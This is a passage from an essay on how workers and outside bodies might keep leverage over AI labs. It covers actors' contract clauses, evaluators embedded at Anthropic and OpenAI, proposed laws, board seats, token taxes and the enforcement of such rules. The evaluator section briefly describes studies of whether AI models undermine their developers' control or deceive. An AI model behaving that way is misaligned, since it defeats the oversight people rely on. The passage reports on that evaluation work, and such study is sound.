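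The actors' deal has large gaps. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the two sides never defined "significant additional value". The studios also refused to pay a union fund what a human would have earned in a role played by an AI performer, a proposal called the "Tilly Tax" after an AI-generated actress. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, still expects the required bargaining to deter studios because it could take about a month.

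Actors can't strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). A longer period without strikes was the studios' top priority in these negotiations. If AI-generated performers become cheap and convincing by 2029, withholding their labor will give actors much less leverage in the next negotiation. An American employer usually has to keep most terms in place after a union contract expires, but it can impose its final offer once talks reach a deadlock. The West Coast dockworkers who accepted mechanization in exchange for compensation in 1960 were safer, because the ports still needed people to run the cranes.

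### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

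METR kept the right to disclose when Anthropic removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Otherwise, readers of METR's November report might not have known that most of the best evidence was missing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people have four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. The six may publicly explain what limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks to check OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements, especially because nobody forced OpenAI to make them,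 but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few people, close social ties to lab staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research center with some lab employees. Gyges is right about METR's authority, but an evaluator can still help by telling workers, voters and lawmakers things that a lab's managers would otherwise keep to themselves.

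Short visits by evaluators are not enough for lasting protection. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

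Workers' pressure clearly won the Hollywood clauses, but there is much less evidence that it put evaluators inside the labs. The July petition and public criticism from Anthropic's staff may have influenced when the companies offered access. But Amodei already wanted slower development, the companies had made a similar pledge in an agreement with the White House, and OpenAI was matching a rival. Neither company is known to have offered access in return for its staff dropping a threat.

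### Laws and seats on boards

Amodei wants Congress to require some of these commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier lab. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei opposes a general pause.

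A law like this could protect people even if lab staff lost all their leverage, because the government would enforce it. But there is no public sign that lab staff forced Amodei to propose it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Lab employees who want the law could still use their leverage to stop their employers from weakening it in Congress.

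Britain's TUC argues that workers everywhere should act now because employers and governments both need their support. Only one in six British companies is taking up AI, and managers often don't know where it would help. Ford recently rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. Politicians also face voters who worry about AI. The TUC wants workers to negotiate higher pay or shorter hours, and to win a legal right to influence how employers use high-impact AI.

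Employers will probably need workers' help less as they learn to use AI, and workers who share what they know will speed that up. Politicians are likely to need votes for much longer, so workers have good reason to use their leverage at work to win laws, which voters can defend later.

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, makes a similar case in *Strike while AI is hot*. It wants employers to have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff before introducing it, and workers to sit on company boards. It also proposes a levy to pay for benefits that workers could take from job to job and spend on training, legal help or union membership. These benefits would help people who have little leverage at any one workplace, but if the levy came out of wages, the money would run low when many people lost their jobs.

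Board seats have a similar weakness. German law gives workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 employees, though the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. Workers get a third of the seats in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and usually none in smaller ones. A lab that replaced most of its staff with AI agents could therefore escape such a rule. Lasting board seats would require a rule that doesn't depend on headcount.

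### Taxing AI early

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on AI use. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A 10% tax would add $10 to a customer's $100 bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count, because the AI company could misreport it. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

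Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before AI revenue removes their incentive to look after citizens. Like Drago and Laine, they compare this situation to that of oil states, where they write that most people live in abject poverty. They count Oman among these states, but it is a poor example because child deaths fell so far there.

The tax could also make the problem worse by giving the government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, which is one of the conditions that could lead to gradual disempowerment. Passing the tax early would protect people only if they could also make sure they got the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so.

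The tax also wouldn't do much to slow AI research. It would apply to sales to final customers but not to businesses, and a lab that uses its own agents for research doesn't sell them to anyone.

### Who enforces the rules afterward?

Each of these protections needs people with enough power to enforce it, so it may weaken as workers lose the leverage that won it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rulers can't take the vote back, because excluding people becomes harder once they have formed political parties. But France, one of their own examples, gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year.

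Britain's new voters kept their rights, but they also kept working in mines and factories, and millions later fought in its armies, so their rulers had reasons besides the law to respect those rights. People whose work AI had taken over might have only the law to protect them.

Courts can help people who have no leverage. An actor whom a studio no longer needed could still win damages in arbitration. But judges usually can't enforce a right that lawmakers have repealed or a contract that has expired.

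Rival companies could also enforce rules, because each benefits from making the others obey. A lab that had to wait 60 days before using a new model would have a strong reason to report a competitor that waited only ten. Countries could watch each other in the same way if a treaty allowed inspections. But rivals that all disliked a rule might lobby together to end it, and they would have little reason to defend one that protected their own employees' jobs.

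Voters are probably more dependable, since people keep the vote when they lose their jobs. Alaskans still receive a dividend, and their politicians argue about its size nearly every year. But voters can't defend a rule if they don't know that a company is breaking it, so they would depend heavily on evaluators, journalists and employees willing to speak out.

Rules that keep people in key roles could renew workers' leverage rather than substitute for it. Suppose a law barred labs from starting a major training run until five qualified people had approved it. Those people could refuse to approve each new run, however good AI agents became at research. Requiring a minimum number of writers on a television series has a similar effect on a small scale, because a studio that has to employ writers can still lose them to a strike.

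Such a role could easily become a formality. If AI agents sent a reviewer 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have 72 seconds for each and would probably approve almost everything. A lab could also hire people who rarely objected and fire anyone who objected often. The law would have to limit the number of decisions, protect reviewers from dismissal and let someone outside the lab appoint some of them. A lab would give up far more by accepting these rules than by publishing another set of principles, so its staff would probably have to demand them while a walkout could still hurt the lab.
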